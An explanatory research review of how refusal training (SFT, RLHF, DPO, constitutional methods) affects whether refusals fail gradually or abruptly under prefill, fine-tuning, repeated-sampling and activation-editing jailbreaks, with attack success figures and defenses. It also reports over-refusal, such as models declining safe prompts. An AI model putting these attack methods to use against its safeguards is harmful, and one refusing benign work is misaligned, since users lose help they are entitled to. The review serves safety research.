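# How Post-Training Methods Affect Whether AI Safety Behavior Fails Gradually or Abruptly

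## How refusals are trained and how their failure is measured

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Companies train these programs further to make assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and part of that later training teaches the assistant to refuse requests for help with, for example, a weapon, a fraud or a harassment campaign. Refusal is a learned tendency rather than a rule fixed in the software. People can weaken it or get around it by using long prompts, trying repeatedly, writing the start of the model's answer, training the model a little more, or editing its internal numbers directly.

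As an attack gets stronger, the share of harmful requests that a model answers sometimes rises gradually and sometimes stays near zero before jumping. A tester who only has time for weak attacks will notice a gradual failure but may miss an abrupt one entirely. Developers have several ways of training refusals, which differ in what they give the model to learn from, so the choice of method could plausibly affect how refusals fail. Whether it does is an empirical question, and a hard one to settle because "gradual" and "abrupt" depend on what one measures and on which axis.

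### One request, two models

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that when Meta's assistant Llama-2-7B-Chat was asked for detailed instructions on breaking into someone's house, its reply began "I cannot fulfill your request." Meta built the assistant from Llama-2-7B, a base model that had only been pretrained on text. A base model continues the text it is given, and a question is often followed by an answer. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, with GPT-4 judging the outputs, the base model produced harmful material for 68.6% of them and the assistant for none. For Google's Gemma-7B, the rate was 85.4% before further training and 2.1% after it.

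Both versions of the model write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the request and what it has written so far. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model writes refusals the same way, and it refuses because training has made the opening words of a refusal very likely. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the benchmark's instructions.

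To see how much training has changed a model, researchers compare the two sets of next-token probabilities. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) writes as

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\log P(x) - \log Q(x)\right].$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of model P from model Q is the average difference between the log probabilities that P and Q assign to tokens drawn from P. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as their predictions diverge. In an invented example, an assistant begins its answer with "I" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time, while its base model uses them 20% and 80% of the time. The divergence of the assistant from the base model is then 0.9 × log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15 with natural logarithms. Researchers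 can compute KL divergence at every position in an answer to see where training had its effect. Developers also use it during training as a penalty that keeps a model close to an earlier version of itself.

### What each method gives the model to learn from

Predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following instructions "helpfully and safely" (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues partly corrected this mismatch by training their InstructGPT models, the direct forerunners of ChatGPT, in stages. Most later assistants have been trained with some form of the same stages.

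The simplest stage is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. Someone writes a good answer to a prompt, which for a harmful prompt is a refusal. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make each token of that answer more probable given the tokens before it. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage. The training data gives the model answers to imitate but no information about which other answers would have been bad, or how bad.

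Reinforcement learning from human feedback, RLHF, adds that information. Labelers compare several of the model's answers to a prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers they preferred. The main model then writes answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Formally it looks for the model π that maximizes

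$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{KL}\left(\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{ref}(y|x)\right),$$

where x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward, and π_ref the model as it stood before this stage. The number β sets how heavily the KL penalty weighs. Without the penalty the model could drift toward strange text on which the reward model's scores mean little. The feedback here is one score for a whole answer, and only for answers that the model actually writes. An answer it never writes earns neither reward nor penalty, a fact that matters a good deal once an attacker starts writing the answer for it.

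Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, kept this method but changed where the judgments come from. Their earlier assistant at Anthropic had learned from human feedback to dodge hard questions, because crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers. In the new procedure, a model trained only to be helpful answers harmful prompts, criticizes its own answer against a written principle, and rewrites it. It repeats this several times, drawing principles at random from a list of around ten. The revised answers become the examples for SFT. A model then picks the better of two answers according to a principle, and its choices, combined with human labels for helpfulness, train the preference model used in reinforcement learning. The resulting assistant tends to explain its objection instead of giving a stock apology. A constitutional model has therefore been through both imitation and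 reinforcement learning, and if it fails differently from an RLHF model, the cause may be the principles, the explanatory style of its refusals, or the amount of data.

Direct preference optimization, DPO, drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the RLHF objective has an exact solution, and that one can rearrange the solution so that the model's own probabilities play the part of the reward. What remains is a loss on pairs of answers:

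$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

In safety training, the preferred answer y_w is typically a refusal and the rejected answer y_l is a harmful reply. Each fraction divides an answer's probability under the current model by its probability under the frozen reference model, so its logarithm measures how far training has moved the model toward or away from that answer. The function σ maps the difference between the two logarithms to a number between 0 and 1. At the start, the model equals its reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on each pair is log 2, about 0.69. The loss shrinks as the model moves toward the refusal more than toward the harmful reply. Each update pushes up the probability of the refusal and pushes down that of the harmful reply, most strongly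 on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. Because the loss depends only on the difference, it can fall even while the refusal becomes less probable, provided that the harmful reply's probability falls proportionally faster.

A related method, ORPO, also trains on such pairs. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced circuit breakers, which train the model so that its internal activity is disrupted when it starts to produce harmful content. This method doesn't target the wording of refusals. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes another method, for reasoning models, in which the model learns the text of a safety policy and learns to reason through it before answering.

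### The degradation curve

The basic measurement is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully under a given attack. The rate at one attack strength gives little information about whether the model fails gradually or abruptly. Plotting the rate against attack strength gives a degradation curve.

How dose is measured depends on the attack. For a prefill, where the attacker writes the start of the model's answer, it is the number of tokens supplied. For prompts filled with examples of an assistant misbehaving, it is the number of examples, and for repeated attempts, it is the number of tries. For later training, it is the number of training steps or examples. For direct tampering, it is the size of the change to the model's weights or to its activations, the values it computes as it processes text. These units can't be converted into one another, so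 there is no contradiction if a model fails abruptly on one scale and gradually on another.

Abruptness can be measured as the range of attack strength over which the attack success rate rises from 10% to 90% of requests. A narrow range means abrupt failure. The measure is adapted from electronics, where engineers time a signal's rise from 10% to 90% of its final height. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs, and the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Linear interpolation puts the 10% crossing before the end of the first step. The rate had not reached 90% when the measurements stopped, so the range is at least slightly more than five steps. For curves that level off far below 90%, the range is undefined and the plateau should be reported instead.

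The choice of axis is a more awkward problem. The two models in this table are invented, and the attack is a prompt containing some number of bad examples.

| Invented model | Examples at 10% success | Examples at 90% success | Range, linear scale | Range, logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20 | 19 examples | 20-fold |
| B | 200 | 400 | 200 examples | 2-fold |

On a linear scale, model A collapses over a range of 19 examples and model B over a range of 200, so A's failure looks more abrupt. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same width, B's failure looks more abrupt, because B withstands many examples and then collapses within a single doubling, while A takes more than four. Both readings are valid, but the linear range is closer to what a defender cares about if each extra example takes the attacker the same effort, and the logarithmic range is closer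 if attackers can easily move from ten examples to a thousand. A paper's claim that a failure is "sudden" is therefore incomplete unless it names the scale.

Training can alter a curve in more than one respect: where it starts, how fast it climbs, and what shape it has. Repeated attempts make a clean illustration. If each try at a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, a formula that Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, use to show how a 1% chance per try becomes roughly 60% over 90 tries. Pushing their formula a little further, a request with p = 1% reaches 10% success after about 10 tries and 90% after about 229. Better training that cuts p to 0.1% moves those points to about 105 and 2,300. The ratio between them is 22 in both cases, and it stays near 22 for any small p.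 Plotted on a logarithmic axis, the better model has the same curve slid to the right. On a linear axis its failure seems to have become ten times more gradual, though all that changed was the starting level. (Real curves average over many requests with different values of p, and an average can look smooth when individual requests give way at sharp thresholds.)

Results from some experiments fit a power law, in which resistance falls as C × n^(−α) when the attack has strength n. The intercept C is the starting level of resistance, and the exponent α is the rate at which it falls. If n is the number of examples the attacker uses, training that doubles C and leaves α at, say, 0.5 forces the attacker to use four times as many to get the same result. This helps, but an attacker who keeps adding examples will still succeed. Training that lowers α would increase the number of examples needed for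 each further reduction in resistance.

Curves for later fine-tuning involve two easily confused training methods, the one that installed the refusals and the one that eroded them. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, Meta had installed the refusals with a mixture that included preference training, and the researchers then eroded them with SFT. If replacing SFT with DPO in the second stage slowed the erosion, that would show something about DPO as a way of changing a finished model. Testing whether refusals installed by DPO last longer requires varying the first stage while holding the second fixed.

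### The refusal direction

Everything described so far uses only the model's prompts and answers. Some attacks work on the model's internals instead, and they rely on a finding about how refusal is represented there. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) averaged these points over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The difference is an arrow from "harmless" to "harmful", and the best such arrow for each model is its refusal direction.

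In 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, removing the component of the activations along this direction stopped the model from refusing most harmful requests. Adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful." The direction appeared both in models aligned by fine-tuning (Qwen and Yi) and in models that had gone through preference optimization (Llama and Gemma). This suggests that the training method may not matter much, at least for this kind of attack, but the evidence is weak because the model families differ in many ways besides their safety training.

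A permanent version of the edit does show a difference between model families. Its attack success rate was 79.2% on Qwen 7B but 22.6% on Llama-2 7B when each model ran with its default system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Without the system prompt, Llama's rate was 79.9%, so its protection depended largely on the prompt, which anyone with the weights can remove.

Later work has complicated the claim that a single direction controls refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), as *Minionese* (2026) summarizes them, found cones of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for recognizing harm from a direction for refusing. On that account, a model can still recognize a request as harmful after an attack has disabled refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language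 Models*, computed directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer, and found them clearly distinct. But pushing the model along any of them had almost the same effect, with refusals of harmful and innocent requests rising together as the push got stronger.

### What counts as a refusal, and what counts as a failure

Over-refusal, or refusing innocent requests, is an easy way to get a flat degradation curve, because a model that declines everything has an attack success rate of zero at every attack strength. *XSTest* (2023) measures over-refusal with 250 safe prompts that sound risky. The original Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them, and GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%.

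*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found practically no correlation (r = −0.032) across 21 open-weight models between over-refusal, meaning refusal of benign prompts, and harmful compliance with toxic ones. Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of benign prompts, including a request for help with a website for debate and free speech, and complied harmfully with 0.30% of toxic ones. Qwen-2.5-7B's rates were 0.80% and 0.16%. Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both, at 40.70% and 11.70%. Even direct training on refusals can leave both errors in place. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a model tested right after SFT on fixed refusals refused 76.0% of XSTest's unsafe prompts and 9.2% of its safe ones. A comparison of training methods that reports attack success but not over-refusal can't distinguish a more robust model from one that also refuses more benign prompts.

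The measured success of a jailbreak, meaning any trick for getting around refusal training, depends on how the answers are judged. Early studies searched each answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted it as a success if they found none, whether or not it was harmful. Other judges, usually language models, read the answer for harmful content. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives a refusal zero and scores any other answer by how specific and convincing it is. The paper compares automated judges with human ratings of 1,361 responses on a scale from 0 to 1. Phrase matching overstated success by 0.484 on average, and its ranking of the jailbreaks was closer to the reverse of the human ranking than to the ranking itself. The paper's own judge was off by 0.012.

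Nguyen and colleagues found that requests translated into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0% of the time when scored by phrase matching, but 2.7% when scored by a judge of content. Of 50 final answers from one model, Vicuna, 31 only translated the request back into English. A model under growing pressure may likewise stop apologizing at one strength and start giving usable harmful answers only at a much higher one, or never. A degradation curve based on phrase matching would show an abrupt failure where the apologies stopped.

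Phrase counts are even less useful for newer models. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method OpenAI used to train GPT-5, in which the reward is an answer's helpfulness multiplied by its safety. The model can score well by offering general guidance and withholding the dangerous details, a response that cannot be sensibly classified with a list of phrases. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test built on biological research prompts, found such partial compliance in 9 of 18 frontier models on questions with both legitimate and dangerous uses. A refusal count cannot show whether those partial answers would help anyone do harm.

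Judges that evaluate content also make mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six of them on the same human-labeled responses. On one dataset, the best judge agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time and counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes. That error rate is tolerable for a single answer, but false positives accumulate over repeated attempts. If an experimenter makes 40 attempts at each request, counts the request as broken when the judge passes any of them, and the judge's errors are independent, the experimenter would count about 91% of requests as broken even if the model never produced anything harmful. Real errors cluster on particular requests, so the true inflation is probably smaller, but it still grows with the number of attempts, which is the variable the experiment uses to look for failure.

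## Answers begun for the model: how deep refusal training reaches

In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's answer, which requires no clever wording or further training. Varying the prefill's length is the most direct way to measure how far into an answer refusal training has any effect. Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that the effect mostly ends after a few tokens, which they called shallow alignment. Their evidence came from older Llama-2 and Gemma models, but later experiments have tested the claim on newer models and with much longer prefills.

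### Refusal phrases on a base model

Qi and colleagues first took the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B and started every answer with a refusal phrase. "I apologize, but I cannot" cut harmful outputs on their benchmark from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Shorter phrases reduced harmful outputs less, and "I apologize" alone left both models at about 14%. Text that begins by declining a request usually goes on to decline it, and the models had learned this pattern in pretraining. So safety training could produce a model that passes ordinary tests just by making a few opening words very likely.

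The existence of this shortcut doesn't prove that developers' training takes it. To check, the researchers paired each instruction with a harmful answer written by a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5. At each position k they gave the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer to both the assistant and its base model, and computed

$$D_{KL}\left(\pi_{aligned}(\cdot|x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{base}(\cdot|x,y_{<k})\right).$$

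In both Llama and Gemma, the assistant's predictions diverged from those of a model without safety training far more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later. A short way into the answer, the two models' predictions were close.

This is enough to protect the model when it writes the whole answer itself, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Suppose training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token from 0.5 to 0.001 and changes nothing else. The whole answer is then 500 times less likely. But if someone else supplies that first token, the rest of the answer is as likely as it was before training.

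Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People don't naturally write examples in which an assistant gets halfway through such an answer and then refuses, and reinforcement learning scores only the answers a model produces. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) also attributes the problem to these models' tendency to stay consistent with the text so far.

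### Most of the failure comes within five tokens

Qi and colleagues measured a degradation curve by giving Llama-2-7B-Chat the first k tokens of each harmful answer, with no system prompt, and letting it finish. The attack success rate was near zero with no tokens supplied, 42.1% with 5 tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. The first 5 tokens therefore accounted for about three quarters of the increase seen at 40, and going from 20 tokens to 40 added only 0.9 percentage points.

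The curve crosses 10% before the fifth token and levels off far below 90%. Strict scoring may partly explain the low plateau, since an answer counted as a success only if GPT-4 gave it the maximum harmfulness score. Under the same judge, 57% is most of the way back to the base model's rate without a prefill.

The paper attributes two other attacks to the same weakness. One adds an automatically optimized string to the request, usually chosen to make the model begin its answer by agreeing. It succeeded on 36.5% of the benchmark's requests. The other tries many sampling settings and keeps the most harmful answer, on the theory that some answers will happen not to begin with a refusal. It succeeded on 54.9%.

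Fine-tuning also affects the opening tokens most. In the experiment from section 1 that trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the first few tokens had the highest loss and the largest gradients, which determine how far each update moves the weights. After a few steps, the model's predictions at those positions differed most from the original model's.

Harmless training data produced a milder version of this. After 10 steps on a dataset of database queries, the attack success rate was 13.6%, and after more than 600 steps it was 14.9%. On a dataset of dialogue summaries, it rose from 22.1% to 25.5% over the same interval. So about 85% to 90% of the damage came in the first 10 steps. Qi and colleagues suggest that assistants also learn stock openings for harmless requests, such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the new examples start directly with the answer. This mismatch causes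 large updates at the same positions as the refusals.

One of their side experiments supports this explanation quite well. They repeated the training with a warm-up, which keeps the first 10 updates small. The final attack success rate fell from 23.4% to 3.8% for the summaries and from 15.4% to 3.3% for the database queries. (These baselines differ slightly from the figures above because they come from separate measurements.) The 100 harmful examples removed most refusals either way, with attack success at 88.9% without warm-up and 89.4% with it. At least in this model, then, the sudden loss of refusals under benign fine-tuning was largely a side effect of large early updates.

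### Training the model to turn back

The paper's first remedy is to write the unnatural examples that normal training data lacks. The researchers collected 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal r and a harmful answer h. Every time training used one of these examples, they drew a number k, which was zero half of the time and otherwise anywhere from 1 to 100. They placed the first k tokens of the harmful answer after the instruction and trained the model to produce the refusal from there. They mixed in harmless instructions x′ with the model's own earlier answers y′, so that it would not change elsewhere. The full objective is

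$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(r\,|\,x,h_{\le k})\right] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y'\,|\,x')\right],$$

with α, the weight on the safety examples, set to 0.2. The resulting training texts read strangely, with a first step of harmful instructions followed abruptly by "I cannot fulfill your request."

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success, original model | Success after recovery training |
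|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized string | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Fine-tuning on dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% |

The divergence from the base model also rose at later positions, as intended. The model became only slightly less useful, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

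The prefill result is strong, but the longest prefill tested was 40 tokens and the training had covered up to 100, so the test stayed within the range used in training. The other rows are harder to interpret because the comparison model had received no extra refusal training, and some of the gain may come from the additional safety examples rather than from their depth. Qi and colleagues also had to apply the remedy to Meta's finished model, because Meta had not released its alignment data. The experiment therefore does not show how a model would behave if its developer had used such examples from the start.

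### Protecting the first tokens during fine-tuning

Their second remedy accepts that refusals sit in the first tokens and tries to keep later fine-tuning from moving them. It replaces the usual SFT loss with

$$-\sum_{t}\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{aligned}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}\right).$$

The ratio, as in DPO, compares the current model with a frozen reference, here the assistant before fine-tuning. Its effect is easiest to see in the gradient, which equals the ordinary SFT gradient multiplied by a weight

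$$w_t = 2\sigma\left(-\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{aligned}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}\right).$$

At the start, the two models give each token the same probability, so the logarithm is zero, the weight is 1, and training proceeds as usual. As fine-tuning makes a token more probable than it was in the original assistant, the weight shrinks and training pushes the probability up less strongly. A larger β_t makes this happen sooner. If a token has become ten times more probable, the weight is about 0.89 with β_t = 0.1 but only 0.02 with β_t = 2. The researchers used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second through fifth, and 0.1 for the rest.

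With this loss, the attack success rate after fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples was 4.6% instead of 88.9% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 1.9% instead of 81.6% for Gemma. Llama still learned to summarize dialogues nearly as well (50.1 against 51.7), but did somewhat worse on school mathematics (37.4% correct against 41.7%). A weak constraint of 0.1 at every position failed to stop the attack, which succeeded 86.2% of the time. A strong constraint of 2 at every position kept the model safe but left it with 2.1% on the mathematics. Constraining five tokens was enough to preserve most of the refusals, which is probably the paper's best evidence that the refusals depended on those tokens.

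The constraint was less reliable on its own than these figures suggest, because the main results also used warm-up. Without warm-up, the attack success rate was 29.1% for the attack using harmful examples and 69.6% for one that trained the model to present itself as an absolutely obedient agent. The method is also only useful to a company that runs fine-tuning as a service and chooses the loss itself, since someone who has downloaded the weights can use the ordinary loss.

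A more recent defense deliberately uses the same few tokens. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to briefly assess the user's intent and state a decision to comply or refuse before writing the rest of the reply. Even before training, forcing the decision to "refuse" made the reply safe in every case, much as the base models had followed a refusal phrase. Reinforcement learning on the decision raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average share of safe replies on five multi-turn benchmarks from 59.9% to 90.4%, but it also raised refusals of the safe prompts in XSTest from 10.0% to 20.4%. The defense depends on the model writing its own opening, which a prefill prevents.

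### Prefills thousands of tokens long

If recovery training covers 100 tokens, an attacker might supply more. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested this with harmful answers from a deliberately misaligned model, which averaged more than 3,500 tokens. The researchers gave the model under test up to 2,500 tokens of an answer as a prefill, let it write 50 more, and searched those 50 for a refusal. On one standard benchmark, a 25-token prefill cut refusal rates from about 100% to below 10% for many models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did better with short prefills, but its refusal rate was below 25% at 100 tokens and fell to between 0% and 15% with longer ones.

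The researchers also tested a version of Google's Gemma-2-9B that had gone through the recovery training described above. It refused about 90% of the time after 100 tokens of harmful text. After 500 tokens, it still refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the benchmark, while the ordinary Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of the time.

| Model | Prefill length in tokens | What happened | Shape of the curve |
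|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0, 5, 40 | Harmful answers: near 0%, 42.1%, 57.0% | Cliff, then plateau |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat after recovery training | 5, 40 | Harmful answers: 2.8%, 4.5% | Nearly flat over a short range |
| Many chat models, including gpt-oss | 0, 25 | Refusals: about 100%, below 10% | Cliff |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100, up to 2,500 | Refusals: below 25%, then 0–15% | Steep early fall, then low plateau |
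| Gemma-2-9B after recovery training | 100, 500 | Refusals: about 90%, 47–61% | Slope |

Zhang and colleagues describe recovery training as an arms race in which refusals collapse again once the attacker goes deeper than the training did, but in their results for Gemma, roughly half of the refusals remained at five times the trained depth. The training seems to have made an abrupt failure gradual, which is the clearest case so far of a training method changing the shape of a failure. The failure was more gradual on a linear scale. The ordinary models lost 90% of their refusals within 25 tokens, while the retrained Gemma took more than 400 tokens to go from 10% lost to 90% lost, though the exact position of its 90% point is unknown. On a logarithmic scale, it is unclear which fall was more gradual, because a fall somewhere between 1 and 25 tokens could span a wider ratio than a fall from 100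 to 500.

The two halves of the table also measure different things. Qi and colleagues had a judge look for harmful content, while Zhang and colleagues looked for refusal phrases, which is a much weaker method. A model that drifted into vague or useless text would count as having failed, and so would one that refused after the 50-token window. The lost refusals are therefore an upper limit on the harmful answers, and the true curves may be somewhat less steep. Outsiders don't know enough about how Claude Sonnet 4 was trained to attribute its curve to any particular method.

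Making a model more resistant to prefills did not always protect it against other attacks. Recovery training cut the average success rate of four kinds of adversarial prompt from 47.0% to 12.0% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but only from 76.5% to 62.5% on Gemma-2-9B. The success rate of one attack, which writes fluent jailbreak prompts, rose from 92% to 94% on Gemma. This fits poorly with the idea that shallow alignment underlies most jailbreaks, since the same Gemma model had become much harder to defeat with a prefill.

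### Harm is still readable after refusals stop

When a model keeps writing a harmful answer, it may no longer represent the answer as harmful, or it may still do so without this leading to a refusal. Zhang and colleagues tested this using the short string of special tokens that marks the start of the assistant's turn in the chat format. Refusal training teaches the model to refuse directly after this marker. The researchers inserted the marker partway through harmful and harmless answers and trained simple linear classifiers, or probes, on the model's activations at that point. These probes distinguished harmful from harmless answers with more than 99.5% accuracy across several model families. Probes trained on the last ordinary token of the answer were less accurate.

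The probe also worked when the model failed to refuse. It flagged 99.7% to 100% of the harmful answers that Gemma-2-9B was continuing after a 500-token prefill, and it wrongly flagged 0.4% of XSTest's safe prompts.

Those prefill scores may overstate how well the probe works. Its harmful training examples came from a jailbroken GPT model and its harmless ones from other collections. The test prefills came from the same kind of jailbroken model, so the probe could have learned in part to recognize the source of the text. That can't be the whole explanation, because the probe also worked on harmful text that the tested models wrote under adversarial prompts, where it reduced average attack success on Gemma from 76.5% to 2.0%.

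A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. So the researchers also let the models write a few tokens after the inserted marker. After 500-token prefills, Gemma-2-9B refused 79% to 94% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, on which they could only approximate the marker through the public interface, returned to refusing at least 90% of the time at all depths. The marker in effect gives the model a new first token, so this is still shallow refusal, working as designed from a new starting point. But the model refused because of text that it had continued before the marker was inserted.

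This evidence suggests that the connection between recognizing harm and refusing is shallower than the recognition itself. The distinction is clearer in a version of Alibaba's Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. The probe detected harm in that model's activations nearly perfectly, but inserting the marker was much less effective at making it refuse. This fits the finding in section 1 that models have separate directions for recognizing harm and for refusing.

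*From Shallow to Deep* (2026) takes the opposite view, that after a compliant opening the model no longer recognizes the malicious intent. The two accounts are partly compatible. While a model is continuing its answer, the activations at its latest token separate harmful from harmless text less well, and for Llama-3.1-8B they became more mixed as the answer grew longer. The clear signal appears at the marker, where the model may be judging the harm afresh from all the preceding text. It seems safe to say that the model can still recognize the harm, but it's less certain that it does so while writing.

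### How long the deepened refusal lasts

The slope that recovery training gave Gemma-2-9B was fragile. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on Alpaca, a standard collection of harmless instructions not aimed at safety, and after 50 steps its refusal rate at a depth of 100 tokens had dropped from 90% to 10%. They attribute the drop to a conflict between ordinary instruction data, which trains the model to continue a response smoothly, and recovery training, which had trained it to break off abruptly.

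Qi and colleagues had reported nearly the reverse: recovery training made Llama-2-7B-Chat more resistant to benign fine-tuning (2.1% attack success after fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, against 23.4% without recovery training). The two teams used different models and fine-tuning methods, and they also tested refusal at different points in the answer. Qi and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model harmful requests directly, which tests refusal at the first token. The later test checked it 100 tokens into an answer. Both results could hold for one model if benign fine-tuning first weakens refusals deeper in an answer and leaves those at the start intact. Measuring a full prefill curve before and after fine-tuning could settle this.

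Recognition of harm lasted longer than refusal. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on Alpaca, the probe still detected more than 99% of harmful answers with a 100-token prefill. After fine-tuning on harmful data, it detected about 90% on Gemma and nearly all on Llama-2. But in the detailed results, the share it missed against the fluent prompts that had jailbroken the retrained Gemma rose from 2% before fine-tuning to 50% after 500 steps of benign fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had either damaged the signal or moved it where the old probe could no longer detect it.

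### One affirmative sentence, two years later

Most of these experiments used finished assistants, whose training mixed several methods. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) started from base models and trained them to refuse, which is a cleaner test of SFT. They trained one version of each model on 240 harmful requests paired with standard refusals, plus ordinary conversations. They trained a second version on a dataset of about the same size built around a "safe role", a fictional character with stated values. This dataset paired the same harmful requests with refusals that gave the character's reasons, and added many personality questions and everyday scenarios answered in character. The attack was a single affirmative sentence at the start of the answer, so the experiment gives one data point per model rather than a curve.

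| Starting model | Attack success with prefill, before safety training | Standard SFT, without → with prefill | Safe-role SFT, without → with prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 75.9% | 6.5% → 65.1% | 1.1% → 23.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 70.4% | 3.1% → 42.6% | 0.9% → 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.6% | 2.0% → 41.3% | 1.2% → 19.6% |
| LRC-4B | 24.7% | 0.2% → 12.7% | 0.2% → 5.0% |

Standard SFT on refusals is plainly vulnerable to one sentence, as the shallow-alignment account predicts. It is not uniformly shallow, though. For Gemma2-2B the sentence undid most of what training had achieved, but the trained Llama3.1-8B still gave harmful answers about 40% less often than the untrained one under the same prefill. (LRC-4B starts low because it had learned from an instruction-tuned model.)

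All four models did better after safe-role training than after standard SFT, and they did not refuse more harmless requests. Llama3.1-8B fully complied with 54.0% of XSTest's safe prompts after safe-role training, against 30.0% after standard SFT. Both versions used the same kind of loss, so the difference must come from the data. The reasons in the refusals, the character and the variety of scenarios all changed together, so it is impossible to tell which of them made the difference.

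The mix of data mattered even within standard SFT, and some of what looks like deep refusal may be over-refusal. In a smaller run with the same refusals but fewer ordinary conversations, Qwen2.5-3B's attack success rate under the prefill was 11.0%, compared with 41.3% in the larger run. It also fully complied with fewer of XSTest's safe prompts (12.4%, compared with 24.0%). Llama3.1-8B's compliance and its attack success rate under the prefill both barely changed between the runs.

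Results were mixed on models that already had instruction training. Safe-role training raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's rate of harmful answers under the prefill from 22.5% to 28.6%. The newer Qwen3-4B-Instruct gave harmful answers to only 2.0% of prefilled requests before any additional training, and standard SFT raised this to 6.7%. So at least one small recent model withstands a short prefill without additional training, and simple refusal training can make such a model's refusals shallower. These results don't show how it would respond after hundreds of tokens of harmful text.

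Pang and colleagues also ran a small RLHF comparison on LRC-4B, using 1% of a public safety dataset and about three and a half minutes of training on four processors. Attack success without a prefill stayed at 37%, and with the prefill it rose from 24.7% to 52.4%. Because this run failed to install any refusals, it can't show how deep RLHF's refusals go.

### Who can still write the opening

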